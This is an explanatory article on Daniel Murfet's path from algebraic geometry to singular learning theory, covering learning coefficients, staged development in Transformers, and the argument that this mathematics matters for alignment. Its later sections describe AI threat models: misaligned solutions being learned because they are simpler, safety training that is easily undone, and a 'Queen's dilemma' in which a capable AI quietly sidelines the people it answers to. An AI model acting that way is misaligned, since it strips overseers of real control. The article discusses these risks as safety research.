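# Daniel Murfet's call for mathematicians to study neural networks

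## How Murfet came from pure mathematics to deep learning, 2013 to 2022

Daniel Murfet is an algebraic geometer who worked for years at the University of Melbourne and now directs research at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation. He asks other mathematicians to study neural networks, the systems behind current artificial intelligence, and to use what they learn to make those systems safer. He wants many of them to do so, and in a forum comment, apparently from 2023, he supported "aggressively" recruiting academics and their students.

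Readers have to piece together Murfet's full case from that comment, some early talks, an interview with Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who later worked with him on AI safety, and later sources. These include a long podcast from May 2024, Filan's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. In 2025, Murfet co-wrote a position paper, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues' *You Are What You Eat* (2025), and helped organise a research programme, the University of Sydney's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety* (2025). His website, The Rising Sea, is mostly useful for dates. It holds lecture notes from his doctoral years and lists of talks, papers and students' theses. Murfet (2016) explains there that the name comes from Alexander Grothendieck, who pictured an unsolved problem as hard ground that the sea slowly surrounds.

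The interview is the fullest source for the years before 2023. GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors forum posts, lists it under 6 February 2023, but the conversation is older, most likely from 2022. Murfet describes showing GPT-3 to a doctoral student who had not heard of it three weeks before, which would have been odd after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. He also speaks of 2021 as roughly the present.

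### Networks, training and alignment

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It can, for example, take a photograph as a list of pixel values, multiply, add and otherwise transform those values in one layer after another, and output an answer such as "cat". At first the parameters are random, and so are the answers. To train the network, a computer runs it on examples and calculates the loss, a number measuring how badly the network did. The computer then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process, often millions of times. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers.

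Engineers choose the data and the network's layout, or architecture, but they do not write the rules that the trained network follows, and they mostly cannot read those rules off the parameters. This is one reason alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend, is hard. A low loss means that the network does well on its training examples, but it does not establish how the network generalises, meaning how it behaves on inputs it was not trained on.

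### From proofs to programs that learn

Murfet began in algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. The mathematics wiki nLab lists Amnon Neeman, a specialist in the more abstract parts of the field, as his doctoral adviser. Murfet told Filan that he had spent decades on algebraic geometry and its overlap with string theory. He then spent some years on linear logic, a system invented by the logician Jean-Yves Girard in which a proof has to account for each use of an assumption.

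Murfet was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, in about 2013 when friends working as deep learning engineers got him interested in the field. He was particularly drawn to the Neural Turing Machine, a version of Alan Turing's abstract computer built so that ordinary training works on it. He approached deep learning through logic. Logicians have long known that a proof of the right kind can be read as a computer program, and a program as a proof. Deep learning is a new way to get a program, by training it on data instead of writing it. This raises the question of whether someone could also learn a proof from data, and what that would show about proofs. By June 2016 Murfet was back in Melbourne, giving a talk with Huiyi Hu called "Linear logic and deep learning".

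Deep learning remained a side interest for Murfet until AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in 2016 (University of Alberta, short history of computer Go). AlphaGo combined a search that played out many possible continuations before choosing a move with two neural networks, one to suggest promising moves and one to judge who was winning. The move-suggesting network was first trained to imitate people. After training on 30 million positions from an online Go server, it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best rival system (McAllester, 2017, lecture slides *AlphaGo*).

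Murfet read the AlphaGo paper closely and focused on a result he thought people had missed. The network still plays well with the search turned off, choosing a good move from the current board without reading ahead. This suggests that much of what looks like reasoning in Go is closer to perception, and that a system that has learned to see a problem in the right way may need only a little additional reasoning.

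He remembered the bare network as having grandmaster strength, but the *AlphaGo tutorial slides* put it at about 3 amateur dan, the level of a strong club player and far below Lee Sedol. A good amateur game with no lookahead is still surprising, so the point about perception holds in a weaker form. Murfet guessed that it also applies to mathematics, and he acted on that guess. In the second half of 2019, the Melbourne seminar whose programme is on The Rising Sea turned to deep learning to understand AlphaGo. Murfet gave the lectures on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and on AlphaGo itself.

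### Scaling laws

The other half of the change came from *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, a paper by Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) at the Chinese company Baidu. They measured how much a network improves when it is given more data. They took networks from four fields (translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition) and trained them on larger and larger slices of the same data, usually doubling the slice each time, until the largest was 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest. For each slice they looked for the network size that did best and measured its error on examples held back from training. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time.

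The answer was a scaling law, a regular relation by which loss or error falls as data, parameters or computation grow. Here it took the form

ε(m) = α · m^β

where m is the number of training examples, ε is the error, α is a constant and β is a negative number that fixes how fast the error falls. On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line. For translation Hestness and colleagues found β ≈ −0.128. Doubling the data then multiplies the error by 2^−0.128, or about 0.915, so the error drops by 8.5%. To cut it in half takes roughly 225 times as much data. That is a slow rate of return, but a very steady one, and a company can plan around it. (The line does not go on for ever. With very little data the network can only guess, and with enough of it the error flattens out at a floor that no amount of data removes.)

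Existing theory mostly predicted β = −0.5 or −1. At −0.5, four times the data would halve the error. The measured values lay between −0.07 and −0.35, and nobody could explain them.

Murfet combined this with what he had taken from AlphaGo. If perception provides most of what reasoning requires, and if perception improves predictably with scale, then reaching human-level reasoning might mainly require building bigger networks. He has said that he did not foresee how fast this would happen. For a while, as academics tend to, he also did little about the belief beyond changing his research. A 2020 essay on scaling by the writer Gwern Branwen shook him. He realised he had been thinking in terms of university budgets. Training a model like GPT-2 looks expensive by that standard, but it costs almost nothing compared with building a chemical plant.

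In the interview, Murfet mistakenly dates the Baidu paper to September 2019 and calls it the first on scaling laws in Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The paper appeared in December 2017, and its translation model was an LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time. He may have been thinking of a related paper from September 2019, *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*. The error doesn't weaken his argument, which depends on scaling laws appearing in more than one kind of network.

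### Are scaling laws universal?

That argument is the scientific half of Murfet's case to mathematicians. People who work on string theory or algebraic geometry set a high bar for what counts as deep, and a curious fact about one network that engineers trained in one particular year will not meet it. Murfet thinks a phenomenon meets it only if it points to something universal, a regularity that holds across many different systems regardless of their details. Scaling laws qualify, in his view. They hold for Transformers and LSTMs, probably for a very large class of other models, and over an enormous range of sizes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an OpenAI paper, reported trends spanning more than six orders of magnitude. Murfet compared his position to that of someone watching steam engines go up during the industrial revolution, who might suddenly find thermodynamics very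 interesting without wanting to build a better engine.

A fluid at its critical point and certain magnets about to lose their magnetism follow the same power laws with the same exponents, although they are made of different materials. Physicists call this universality. By that standard, the Baidu results look promising for the argument, because better architectures lowered α without changing the exponent β. Within one field, the exponent seemed to depend on the task, not on the network's design.

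Later work casts doubt on this strong version of the claim. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022) pointed out that earlier studies of scale had each used a single implementation of the Transformer, so their agreement was weak evidence that architecture makes no difference. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey, reports that research from 2022 showed that "not all architectures scale equally well".

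The weaker version, that the power-law form recurs while the exponents vary, has held up better. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained Transformers on random walks, sequences made by hopping at random from point to point on a network of links. Scaling laws appeared even though the walks had no power laws in their correlations, which counts against the common explanation that networks inherit scaling laws from power laws in language. When the researchers trained on simpler and simpler imitations of language, the exponents shifted steadily. Mathematicians therefore seem to have something general to explain, although no one has established that it is "universal" in the physicist's full sense.

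### A brick in the wall

Murfet's other argument is personal and starts from Lee Sedol's loss to AlphaGo. As Murfet remembers it, Lee told a press conference that losing was sad, but that players would learn a lot from AlphaGo and a new era had begun. Murfet did not believe him. He thought Lee was crushed, and that in one field after another defeated people would say the same brave thing. As Murfet understood it, Lee's ambition was to find new ideas that changed how other people played. Murfet thought those ideas would now come from machines. He admitted that he was guessing and knew no professional players, but Lee did retire in November 2019, saying that AI had made it impossible to reach the top.

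Murfet thought mathematicians were in the same position. He saw mathematics as a wall that people have been building for thousands of years, and a mathematician's reward as adding a brick to it. If Einstein had never lived, someone else would eventually have found general relativity, so what a mathematician does is make a discovery happen sooner. Murfet told Filan that without him a given discovery might take decades longer, and a difference that large was enough to justify a career. But if machines will soon do the same work in 20 seconds for five cents' worth of electricity, those decades shrink to almost nothing, while the sacrifices a mathematician makes, which Murfet does not play down, stay the same. Mathematics moves so slowly that it hardly matters whether "soon" means ten years or thirty.

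The argument applies only to people who share the motive. Someone who does mathematics for the pleasure of understanding it loses nothing when a machine understands it too, just as people still play Go even though machines play it better. Another possible objection is that a machine that produces many new ideas might give mathematicians more to do. Murfet's answer, which is more or less his reading of Lee Sedol, is that mathematicians may have plenty to do but the deep ideas will not be theirs.

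A harder problem is that the argument seems to apply to the mathematics of neural networks too, since a machine could presumably do that for five cents as well. The best answer is that a theory of how these systems learn is most useful while people are still building them, so developing it even a few years earlier could matter a great deal. Murfet said, less formally, that if a machine was going to do mathematics, he cared more about what happened on the way to building it.

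In the AlphaGo years, Murfet expected human-level machines by the end of the century. By 2026, AI systems were proving major theorems. That year Jacob Tsimerman gave up mathematical research just after receiving a Fields Medal. Gowers (2026) reports in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that Tsimerman left partly because he saw little future for the kind of research he liked.

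Murfet moved to deep learning gradually. The talks listed on The Rising Sea for 2019 and 2020 are still largely about his old subjects, and he supervised a thesis on one of them as late as October 2022. By then his students were also writing about phase transitions in neural networks and the algebraic geometry of two-layer networks. He has described the change as noticing that he cared less about his old subjects, and acting on that.

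### Telling the mathematicians

He tried early on to pass this on to colleagues. On 4 May 2018 he spoke to Melbourne's logic group. The abstract, in PhilEvents' *Algebra and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), describes a non-technical survey of algebra and mechanical reasoning from Leibniz to recent work at Google and Facebook, meant to help people think about the role of logic "in an age of artificial intelligence". It contains no call to change fields. In November 2019 he gave a colloquium at Macquarie University called "Mathematics of AlphaGo". Murfet remembers giving colloquiums on AlphaGo in 2017 and 2018 too, and thinks they came too soon.

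Murfet recalls that almost every mathematician he knew around 2020 thought deep learning was a fad and rather stupid, and that many had barely heard of it. When he told them about scaling laws, he says, most thought he had lost his mind. But he was not quite as alone as this recollection suggests. Several Melbourne colleagues, including the mathematical physicist Thomas Quella and the statistician Susan Wei, lectured in the 2019 seminar. Quella and Wei then worked with him on *Deep Learning Is Singular, and That's Good* (Wei, Murfet and colleagues, 2023), which began as a preprint in October 2020.

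Asked in the interview whether serious mathematicians might now take an interest, Murfet said that younger ones increasingly expected computers to prove interesting theorems. But he agreed with the sceptics that the theory of deep learning had not yet produced problems deep enough to hold the interest of people like his friends in algebraic geometry and mathematical physics, and he would not yet have offered them anything from it. The exception was scaling laws. Physicists had begun to look at them, and mathematicians usually follow physicists after a while. He was not yet sure that mathematics could help with alignment at all.

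This left him with a striking phenomenon to show his colleagues but no theory that explained it in terms they knew. He thought he could find one in *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, by the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe. He had opened the book years earlier, decided that it could not possibly be right, and put it away, but he returned to it after the scaling laws.

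## Singular learning theory and its tests on neural networks

Watanabe's book is about singular learning theory (SLT), a theory of Bayesian statistics for models in which different parameters can give the same behaviour. A Bayesian learner starts by giving some weight to every possible setting of the parameters, and each new data point moves weight towards the settings that predicted it well. The resulting distribution is called the posterior. Murfet told Filan that most of what he says about SLT is Watanabe's work, developed over about twenty years with students and a few collaborators, mostly in Japan. Murfet and his colleagues have mainly tried to find out what the theory implies about modern networks.

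### Why neural networks are singular

Much of classical statistics assumes that changing a model's parameters always changes its predictions. This is true of a straight line fitted to data points, because every combination of slope and height gives a different line. Statisticians call such models regular. As data comes in, the posterior narrows around the best line and approaches the shape of a bell curve.

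A neural network can compute the same function with different parameters. For example, a common type of artificial neuron adds up its inputs, passes the total on if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. Doubling every parameter leading into that neuron and halving every parameter leading out of it leaves the network's function unchanged. Models whose parameters can vary in this way are singular, and according to *The Loss Kernel* (2025) they include neural networks of virtually any architecture.

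Murfet agreed with Filan that rescaling alone would be a dull technicality, because a mathematician could count all the rescaled copies as one solution. SLT is interesting because the amount of slack varies between solutions. A network that solves its problem with half of its neurons may leave the other half free to change, which would give it much more slack than a network that needs them all.

The Bayesian information criterion, a standard rule for choosing between models, is a poor guide to singular models such as deep networks. It penalizes a model with d parameters by (d/2) log n, where n is the number of data points. Since d can run into the billions, the rule implies that almost nobody should use a deep network. Wei and colleagues explained in 2020 that the rule assumes the loss curves upwards in every direction around the best solution, whereas singular models have directions in which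 it doesn't curve. Watanabe's correction replaces d/2 with the learning coefficient λ, which can be far smaller.

### The learning coefficient

The learning coefficient measures how much room there is around a solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. A small λ means that the volume shrinks slowly, so there is a lot of room and the solution is simple. In a regular model λ is always d/2.

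Two loss functions of parameters w1 and w2 on the unit square show the difference. The first is w1² + w2². It is below 0.0001 only within 0.01 of the corner (0, 0), a quarter circle with an area of about 0.00008. Here λ = 1, as for any regular model with two parameters.

Now suppose that the loss is w1²w2². Up to a constant, this is the loss of a two-layer network that multiplies its input by w1 and then by w2, when the correct output is always zero. The loss is below 0.0001 wherever w1 times w2 is below 0.01. This region runs along two full edges of the square and has an area of about 0.056, about 700 times that of the quarter circle. Here λ = 1/2 and m = 2. If ε becomes 100 times smaller, the quarter circle's area shrinks 100-fold, but this region's area shrinks only about sevenfold.

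The perfect solutions in this second case form two lines that meet at a corner. The corner is a singularity, a point where the set of solutions stops being a smooth curve, and this is why the theory uses algebraic geometry. Watanabe proved that the volume law holds in general using a theorem by Heisuke Hironaka, which shows how to transform any singularity into simple crossings.

Calculating λ exactly is hard. Murfet described the older literature as more or less one doctoral student per model, using some hard algebraic geometry. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) still deals with very shallow networks, and it gives upper bounds on λ at their singular solutions, not exact values. This difficulty is presumably part of the attraction for a geometer looking for open problems.

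### Accuracy against simplicity

With n data points, a Bayesian learner can roughly tell apart settings whose losses differ by more than 1/n. The region around a solution with loss L therefore ends up with a weight of about e^(−nL), for how well it fits the data, multiplied by V(1/n), for how much room it has. The free energy F of the region is minus the logarithm of this weight, so a lower value means that the posterior favours the region. Putting in the volume law gives Watanabe's formula:

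F = nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + terms that stay bounded

The nL term grows fastest, so with enough data the more accurate solution is always favored. With less data, a simpler solution can be favored over a more accurate one. Suppose solution B has a loss 0.001 lower than solution A, but a λ higher by 5. B's nL term is then lower than A's by 0.001n, and its λ log n term is higher by 5 log n. With 10,000 data points, these differences are 10 and about 46, so A is strongly favored. The differences are equal at roughly 54,500 data points, ignoring the smaller terms.

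The change is abrupt because free energy is a logarithm. At 50,000 data points the odds are about 60 to 1 in favour of A, and at 60,000 they are almost 150 to 1 in favour of B. Watanabe called such jumps phase transitions. The learner holds one kind of solution for a while and then moves quickly to a more complex and more accurate one, which is quite unlike the steadily narrowing bell curve.

The learning coefficient also appears in the theory of generalisation. Watanabe proved that the average error of Bayesian predictions on new data exceeds the lowest achievable error by about λ/n. Some people have suggested that SLT therefore explains why huge networks generalise at all. Filan, prompted by a post by Joar Skalse, was doubtful, because whether they generalise depends on which functions the high-volume regions of parameter space compute. Murfet called the question subtle and said that the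 theorems strictly cover only Bayesian kinds of error.

### Estimating λ in large networks

Nobody can directly measure a volume in a space with a billion dimensions, and Murfet says he was extremely pessimistic about estimating λ for large networks. Susan Wei and Murfet's student Edmund Lau decided to try a cheap method anyway. It starts from a trained network and lets the parameters drift. Each step follows the downhill direction of the loss on a small batch of data, adds random noise, and pulls the parameters back towards their starting point. If there is a lot of room around the solution, the drift barely raises the loss. The estimate is

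λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during the drift − loss at the start)

where β sets how strongly the loss holds the drift back. The drifting procedure is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, and because it stays near one solution the result is called the local learning coefficient. It can tell apart networks trained in different ways even when their losses are similar, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports.

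Estimates can be checked on deep linear networks, which only multiply by one matrix after another. These are one of the few cases where the true value is known, thanks to the mathematician Miki Aoyagi. Lau and Zach Furman tested SGLD on such networks with up to 100 million parameters and got fairly accurate answers, which surprised Murfet. But he cautioned that we can learn little from this about language models, for which "we have basically no idea" whether the values are right.

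In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) ran an independent check on real language models. If the loss stays low in a large region around a solution, it should be possible to store the parameters imprecisely without raising the loss much. They took models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, an open family with saved snapshots from throughout training, and rounded the parameters to coarser and coarser grids until the loss had risen by 0.5. Snapshots with a higher estimated λ needed finer grids, and the relationship was almost linear over a large part of training (R² = 0.98).

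This is encouraging, but less impressive than the number makes it look. Both quantities generally rise during training, so each would also correlate with most other things that do, and the line leaves out some of the snapshots. The estimates were in the hundreds even for models with billions of parameters, which Urdshals and colleagues call unrealistic and list among the method's serious problems. In 2024, Murfet thought changes in the estimate deserved more trust than its absolute size.

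### Stages of training

Murfet thinks the geometry may reflect how a network works inside, as well as giving a measure of size. In *Programs as Singularities* (2025), he and Will Troiani treat Turing machines, which are abstract computers, as special points in a continuous landscape. Two programs can give the same answers by different methods, and they hypothesise that the shape of the landscape around each program encodes its method. Learning would then favour programs that "not only predict well but predict properly". The work returns to Murfet's earlier interest in programs and proofs, though the step from Turing machines to neural networks is still a conjecture.

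The main experimental evidence comes from *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), by Hoogland, Wang and colleagues. They estimated λ throughout the training of two small Transformers and marked a boundary wherever the estimate levelled off. Then they used other measurements to check whether the network had changed internally between consecutive boundaries.

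One network was a language model with about 3 million parameters. In its first 900 steps, it learned which word tends to follow which. (Strictly, these models work with tokens, which can be pieces of words.) From then until step 6,500, it learned common phrases of three or four words and began to use the position of words in the text. Between steps 6,500 and 17,000, it built an induction circuit. If "Harry Potter" has appeared earlier in a text and "Harry" appears again, this circuit lets the model predict "Potter". The circuit consists of attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that fetch information from earlier in the text. Some fetch information from the previous word, and others find where the current word occurred earlier.

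The other network had about 50,000 parameters and a purely mathematical task. Each input was a list of examples that followed a hidden linear rule, and the network had to infer the rule and apply it to a new case. In the first 1,000 steps it learned to guess zero regardless of the examples, which is the best guess possible without using them. By step 40,000 it had learned to use the examples.

The estimated λ then fell from step 40,000 to step 320,000, which doesn't fit the simple story of rising complexity. During this period the network kept improving on ordinary inputs but became worse at handling unusually large ones, and many of the parameters in its last normalisation layer, which rescales the signal before the output, went to zero. The language model's λ also fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500. The free energy formula allows for this, since at equal loss a lower λ means a lower free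 energy. Murfet told Filan that a Bayesian learner might eventually choose "among perfect solutions depending on their complexity". Hoogland and colleagues nevertheless call a full explanation an open problem.

Their boundaries do seem meaningful, since similar ones appeared when the researchers repeated the training from different random starting points, and ordinary measures of curvature didn't show them clearly in the mathematical task. But the researchers searched for matching changes after drawing the boundaries, and they found nothing notable in the last of each network's five stages. They also haven't shown that the changes in geometry cause the changes in structure.

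It is less clear whether large models have stages at all. Murfet guesses that they learn too many things at once for the whole network to pause. One part may be learning a piece of grammar while another memorises the names of US presidents, so the total loss falls smoothly. Researchers can study the parts separately by freezing every parameter except those of one attention head and estimating λ for that head. George Wang and colleagues did this in October 2024 for a 3-million-parameter Transformer, and found that they could use the resulting curves to distinguish heads that do different jobs.

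### Data and rewards, 2025 and 2026

More recent work uses the same tools to study how training data shapes a network. A susceptibility measures how much one part of a network responds when the mix of data changes slightly, for example to include more computer code. Garrett Baker, Murfet and others introduced the method for small language models in April 2025. *Embryology of a Language Model*, which Timaeus' *Latest News* dates to 1 August 2025, used susceptibilities to draw pictures of a small model's structure as it formed.

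*Patterning* (2026) reverses the method by looking for data that would produce a structure the designer wants. If two algorithms fit the training data equally well, the free energy formula implies that the posterior will favour the one with the lower λ. A designer who could change the data in a way that shifts λ could therefore, in principle, choose between them. This part of the programme bears most directly on alignment, but it is affected by any flaws in the estimates of λ and susceptibilities, which both depend on samples from the posterior.

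Watanabe's theory was originally about predicting data, but AI developers also train systems by reward. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) partly extended the theory to this kind of training. Regret is how far a policy (a way of choosing actions) falls short of the best possible reward. They proved that a generalised posterior over policies obeys the same kind of law, with complexity measured by the local learning coefficient λ of the regret. Learning should therefore move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. When they trained an agent in a small grid world by ordinary gradient methods, regret dropped sharply as λ rose, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". This may be the strongest of the recent results for mathematicians because it includes a theorem, but a grid world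 is much simpler than a language model.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian updating

All of Watanabe's theorems describe a learner that weighs every parameter setting, whereas real training adjusts a single setting step by step to reduce the loss. It is not obvious that the two should end up in the same place or pass through the same stages. Even the n in the formula has no clear counterpart in training, where the dataset is fixed and the number of steps grows.

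Murfet concedes that nobody has proved the connection and doubts that anyone will soon. He offers mostly empirical evidence instead. In a small model that he studied with Zhongtian Chen and others in 2023, both Bayesian learning and gradient descent jumped between solutions, and the jumps showed up in the estimated λ. Deep linear networks also tend to learn simple approximations before complex ones. Murfet adds that the local learning coefficient makes sense without a Bayesian interpretation, as a description of how perturbing the parameters changes the loss. If it keeps matching the structures that researchers find by other means, he expects the missing proof to "seem a little bit academic".

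That is a reasonable defence of λ as a measurement tool. It gives much less support to the free energy formula as an explanation of why training finds one solution rather than another, and *Patterning* depends on that explanation. The formula also has a problem in the Bayesian setting, because it holds as n goes to infinity, and *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) notes that even a huge dataset is far from infinite for a deep network. Murfet found that in the 2023 model the bounded terms, which the theory mostly ignores, were large enough to matter.

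Sampling is the least reliable step. The theorems that guarantee SGLD's accuracy rely on conditions that don't hold for all neural networks. Urdshals and colleagues also found that the choice of β affects the answer, though in principle it shouldn't, and the one value with a theoretical justification was too small to give stable results.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) of the University of California, Los Angeles, report an outside test of the method. They studied how Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, closes nested brackets. By switching off parts of the model and observing the effects, they identified 26 of its 144 components as responsible for the task. They then ranked all 144 by their geometry and by the effect of removing each one. At the end of training the two rankings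 agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64, but on brackets in natural text the correlation was only 0.16.

Ji and colleagues also found that SGLD at its standard settings moves each parameter by several times its own size. The network then no longer makes the same predictions, so the sampler has left the neighbourhood it is supposed to measure. When they kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, the loss looked almost exactly quadratic, and the correction for non-quadratic terms was typically about 0.03% of the estimate. The estimate also kept growing as they increased the resolution, although in theory it should converge to λ.

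This is awkward for SLT, whose main claim is that the loss near a trained network's parameters is not shaped like a bowl. Yet the wandering sampler's estimates followed the model's progress in learning how far back the last unclosed bracket was, and none of the local measures did. The result covers one model and one artificial task, but it suggests that the standard estimates can detect learning even if they do not measure the λ in Watanabe's theorems.

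## The case that this mathematics matters for alignment, 2023 to early 2025

Murfet began studying singular learning theory out of curiosity about neural networks, and at first he did not expect it to make them safer. When Gietelink Oldenziel asked in the interview whether deep mathematics could help with alignment, Murfet said it was "not yet obvious to me". He was not sure that alignment was possible. He found the argument that capable AI systems would be dangerous short and robust, but the proposals for keeping them safe seemed to him to need a good deal of luck.

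Murfet told Filan that he had at first been just as discouraging to Gietelink Oldenziel, answering no when asked whether SLT was relevant to alignment. The alignment research that made sense to him as a mathematician came from people like Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, and it seemed far from statistics.

### Why Murfet changed his mind

Murfet had known about the alignment problem for years from the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want. Murfet thought the problem was serious but not pressing, because AI did not work. The scaling laws later convinced him that AI would work, but he did not connect this with Wiener's warning until Gietelink Oldenziel's questions prompted him to. He had also found it hard to imagine an AI system pursuing goals of its own until he saw that GPT-3 could pick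 up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

Murfet's idea that SLT, a theory of Bayesian statistics, would help with alignment came from an analogy with developmental biology. Biologists can learn a lot about an organ by watching it form in the embryo. SLT predicts that learning also happens in stages, so perhaps researchers could understand the structure inside a network by watching it form during training.

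Murfet had a sketch of this by mid-2023, when people from the two fields met for a summit in Berkeley. The April announcement, *Singularities against the Singularity*, expressed hope for new tools to detect phase transitions during training. The summit ran from 19 June to 1 July, with a week of tutorials followed by a week of research talks. In *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023*, Lin (2023) wrote that understanding the knowledge and computation inside an AI system "will not solve AI alignment on its own", but that real progress would probably require it.

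*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 12 July 2023), which Murfet wrote with three co-authors, proposed a research programme. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained network. Developmental interpretability uses tools from SLT to study how a network's internal structure forms during training. The aim was to find the phase transitions and work out what the network acquires at each one. A commenter on the post gave a good safety reason for studying these transitions. Between them, a network changes slowly, so observers can see where it is heading, but at a transition their extrapolations fail.

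Kosoy reviewed the proposal and called it one of the most interesting in alignment, but disagreed with its emphasis. Kosoy thought SLT's potential to explain generalisation should be central, whether or not phase transitions turned out to matter.

### Timaeus

In late October 2023 Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Gietelink Oldenziel announced Timaeus, an organisation to carry out the programme, with a grant of $142,000. Timaeus listed Murfet as research director in one version of the announcement, but in another it left him out of the core team and credited him with establishing the research agenda. He was still at the University of Melbourne, and in its report on its first four months Timaeus described a team of six working closely with his group there.

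The founders planned from the start to recruit scientists. They thought that AI safety had too few senior researchers, and that they could use SLT to bring in established mathematicians and physicists by giving them concrete projects close to what they already knew. They also hoped to pilot a course in Melbourne called "Mathematical Methods in AI Safety" in late 2024.

The announcement acknowledges that nobody knew how common phase transitions were in real training, or whether they made a good target for alignment. A reader asked whether anyone had shown them outside toy models. The reader argued that a loss curve that stays flat, drops and flattens out again is not enough evidence, because it can also appear when a network has to learn several components that work only in combination. One of the researchers replied that their theory supplies a further test, which is that the estimated learning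 coefficient should be higher after the drop than before it. But the researcher conceded that nobody had yet established Bayesian phase transitions in larger networks.

### How data shapes structure

Murfet and his colleagues eventually settled on an argument that does not depend on sudden transitions. Its mature form appears in the February 2025 position paper by Pepin Lehalleur and seven co-authors, with Murfet listed last.

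The case begins with the fact that many different networks can do equally well on the same data. Two networks can have the same loss and the same score on a safety test but compute their answers differently, so they may behave differently in situations that neither the training nor the test covered. A developer therefore cannot tell from the test score which of the two networks they have.

Developers mostly choose the data a model learns from and hope that the structure they want forms inside it. In instruction tuning, they train the model on examples of requests and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. Newer methods start from written principles.

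Some patterns in data run much deeper than others. Murfet's example, taken from the alignment researcher Nate Soares, is arithmetic. Countless scenes in the world obey it, so much of the data pushes a network to learn it. A rule about which requests to refuse has far less data behind it, perhaps only the examples that the developers supplied. If networks learn deep patterns more firmly, a large change in conditions may break the refusals and leave the arithmetic intact. Soares's slogan for this is "capabilities generalize further than alignment". Critics have attacked the comparison with human evolution that Soares used to support it, but Murfet thinks the point holds without that comparison, as a basic problem in statistics.

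Networks learned simple patterns before complex ones in the stages of training described earlier, and this is some evidence for the premise. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also cite 2023 work in which researchers easily undid a model's safety training, as one would expect if that training had made only shallow changes.

### Simple and misaligned

The free energy formula makes this worry more precise. Suppose that the simple solution A from earlier is misaligned and the more complex solution B is aligned. A Bayesian learner then prefers A until it has seen about 54,500 data points. But loss is an average over all the data, so the gap of 0.001 between their losses depends on how often the two solutions behave differently. If they did so a tenth as often, the gap would be 0.0001 and the learner would need about 670,000 data points before preferring B. This matters for safety because the most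 dangerous situations may rarely occur in training.

Better data would not necessarily remove the problem. Even if developers write thousands of pages of flawless specifications, so that aligned behaviour is the single best solution, the same trade-off applies, and with finite data they may still get a simplification of what they asked for. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues add that companies often prune a model or round off its parameters so that it can run on a phone, which trades some accuracy for lower complexity and could make the problem worse.

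One of their examples is what Murfet calls the "Queen's dilemma", presumably after a monarch who signs everything but decides nothing. An AI system much more capable than people could learn a pattern from its data that human decisions are comparatively poor. It might then sideline people without openly contradicting them, leaving them only formally in control. The pattern would be true, and probably deep, so examples of deference to humans would have to compete with it.

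Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues think misaligned solutions will often be simpler than aligned ones, because human values involve so many contingent rules, edge cases and subtle distinctions. A rough heuristic that satisfies most of the training examples could need far fewer effective parameters. The mathematics does not establish that misaligned solutions are simpler, and one could argue that a model trained on a vast amount of human writing has already learned a great deal about what people value, so acting on that knowledge might add little complexity.

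Their experimental example, small Transformers trained on the hidden-rule task from the previous section, fits the formula but doesn't help with this question. Such a network can memorise the rules it met in training or learn a more general method. In work by Liam Carroll and others, training first approached the general method, which had the lower estimated learning coefficient, and then moved on to memorisation. So a simpler solution can come first in ordinary training, as it does for a Bayesian learner. But here the simpler solution was also the one that generalised, so a preference for simplicity is not always harmful.

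Murfet has criticised a looser version of the argument. Some alignment researchers had tried to work out which goals a network would acquire by asking which have the shortest description. Murfet told Filan that this is "simply wrong" as an account of what a Bayesian learner prefers. Short instructions are no use if the slightest error ruins them, and in a setting with Turing machines he and Will Troiani found that the learning coefficient also rewards programs that tolerate errors. He suspects that something similar happens in language models, where one attention head sometimes takes over if another fails. If he is right, intuitions about which goals are "simple" are of little use until someone works out what simplicity means for a network.

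### Which structures survive a change in the data?

When the data changes, the loss changes too, and the set of perfect solutions can take a new shape. Algebraic geometers call this kind of change the deformation of a singularity.

The network with parameters w1 and w2 from the previous section is a simple example. Its perfect solutions form two lines that meet at a corner. If the data change slightly, so that the correct output is 0.0001 times the input instead of zero, the solutions become the smooth curve w1w2 = 0.0001 and the corner disappears. A network that had been at w1 = 1, w2 = 0 has to move only 0.0001 to be perfect again, while one that had been at the corner has to move about 0.014, or 140 times as far. Both networks had a loss of exactly zero before the change, so no one could have told them apart by their performance.

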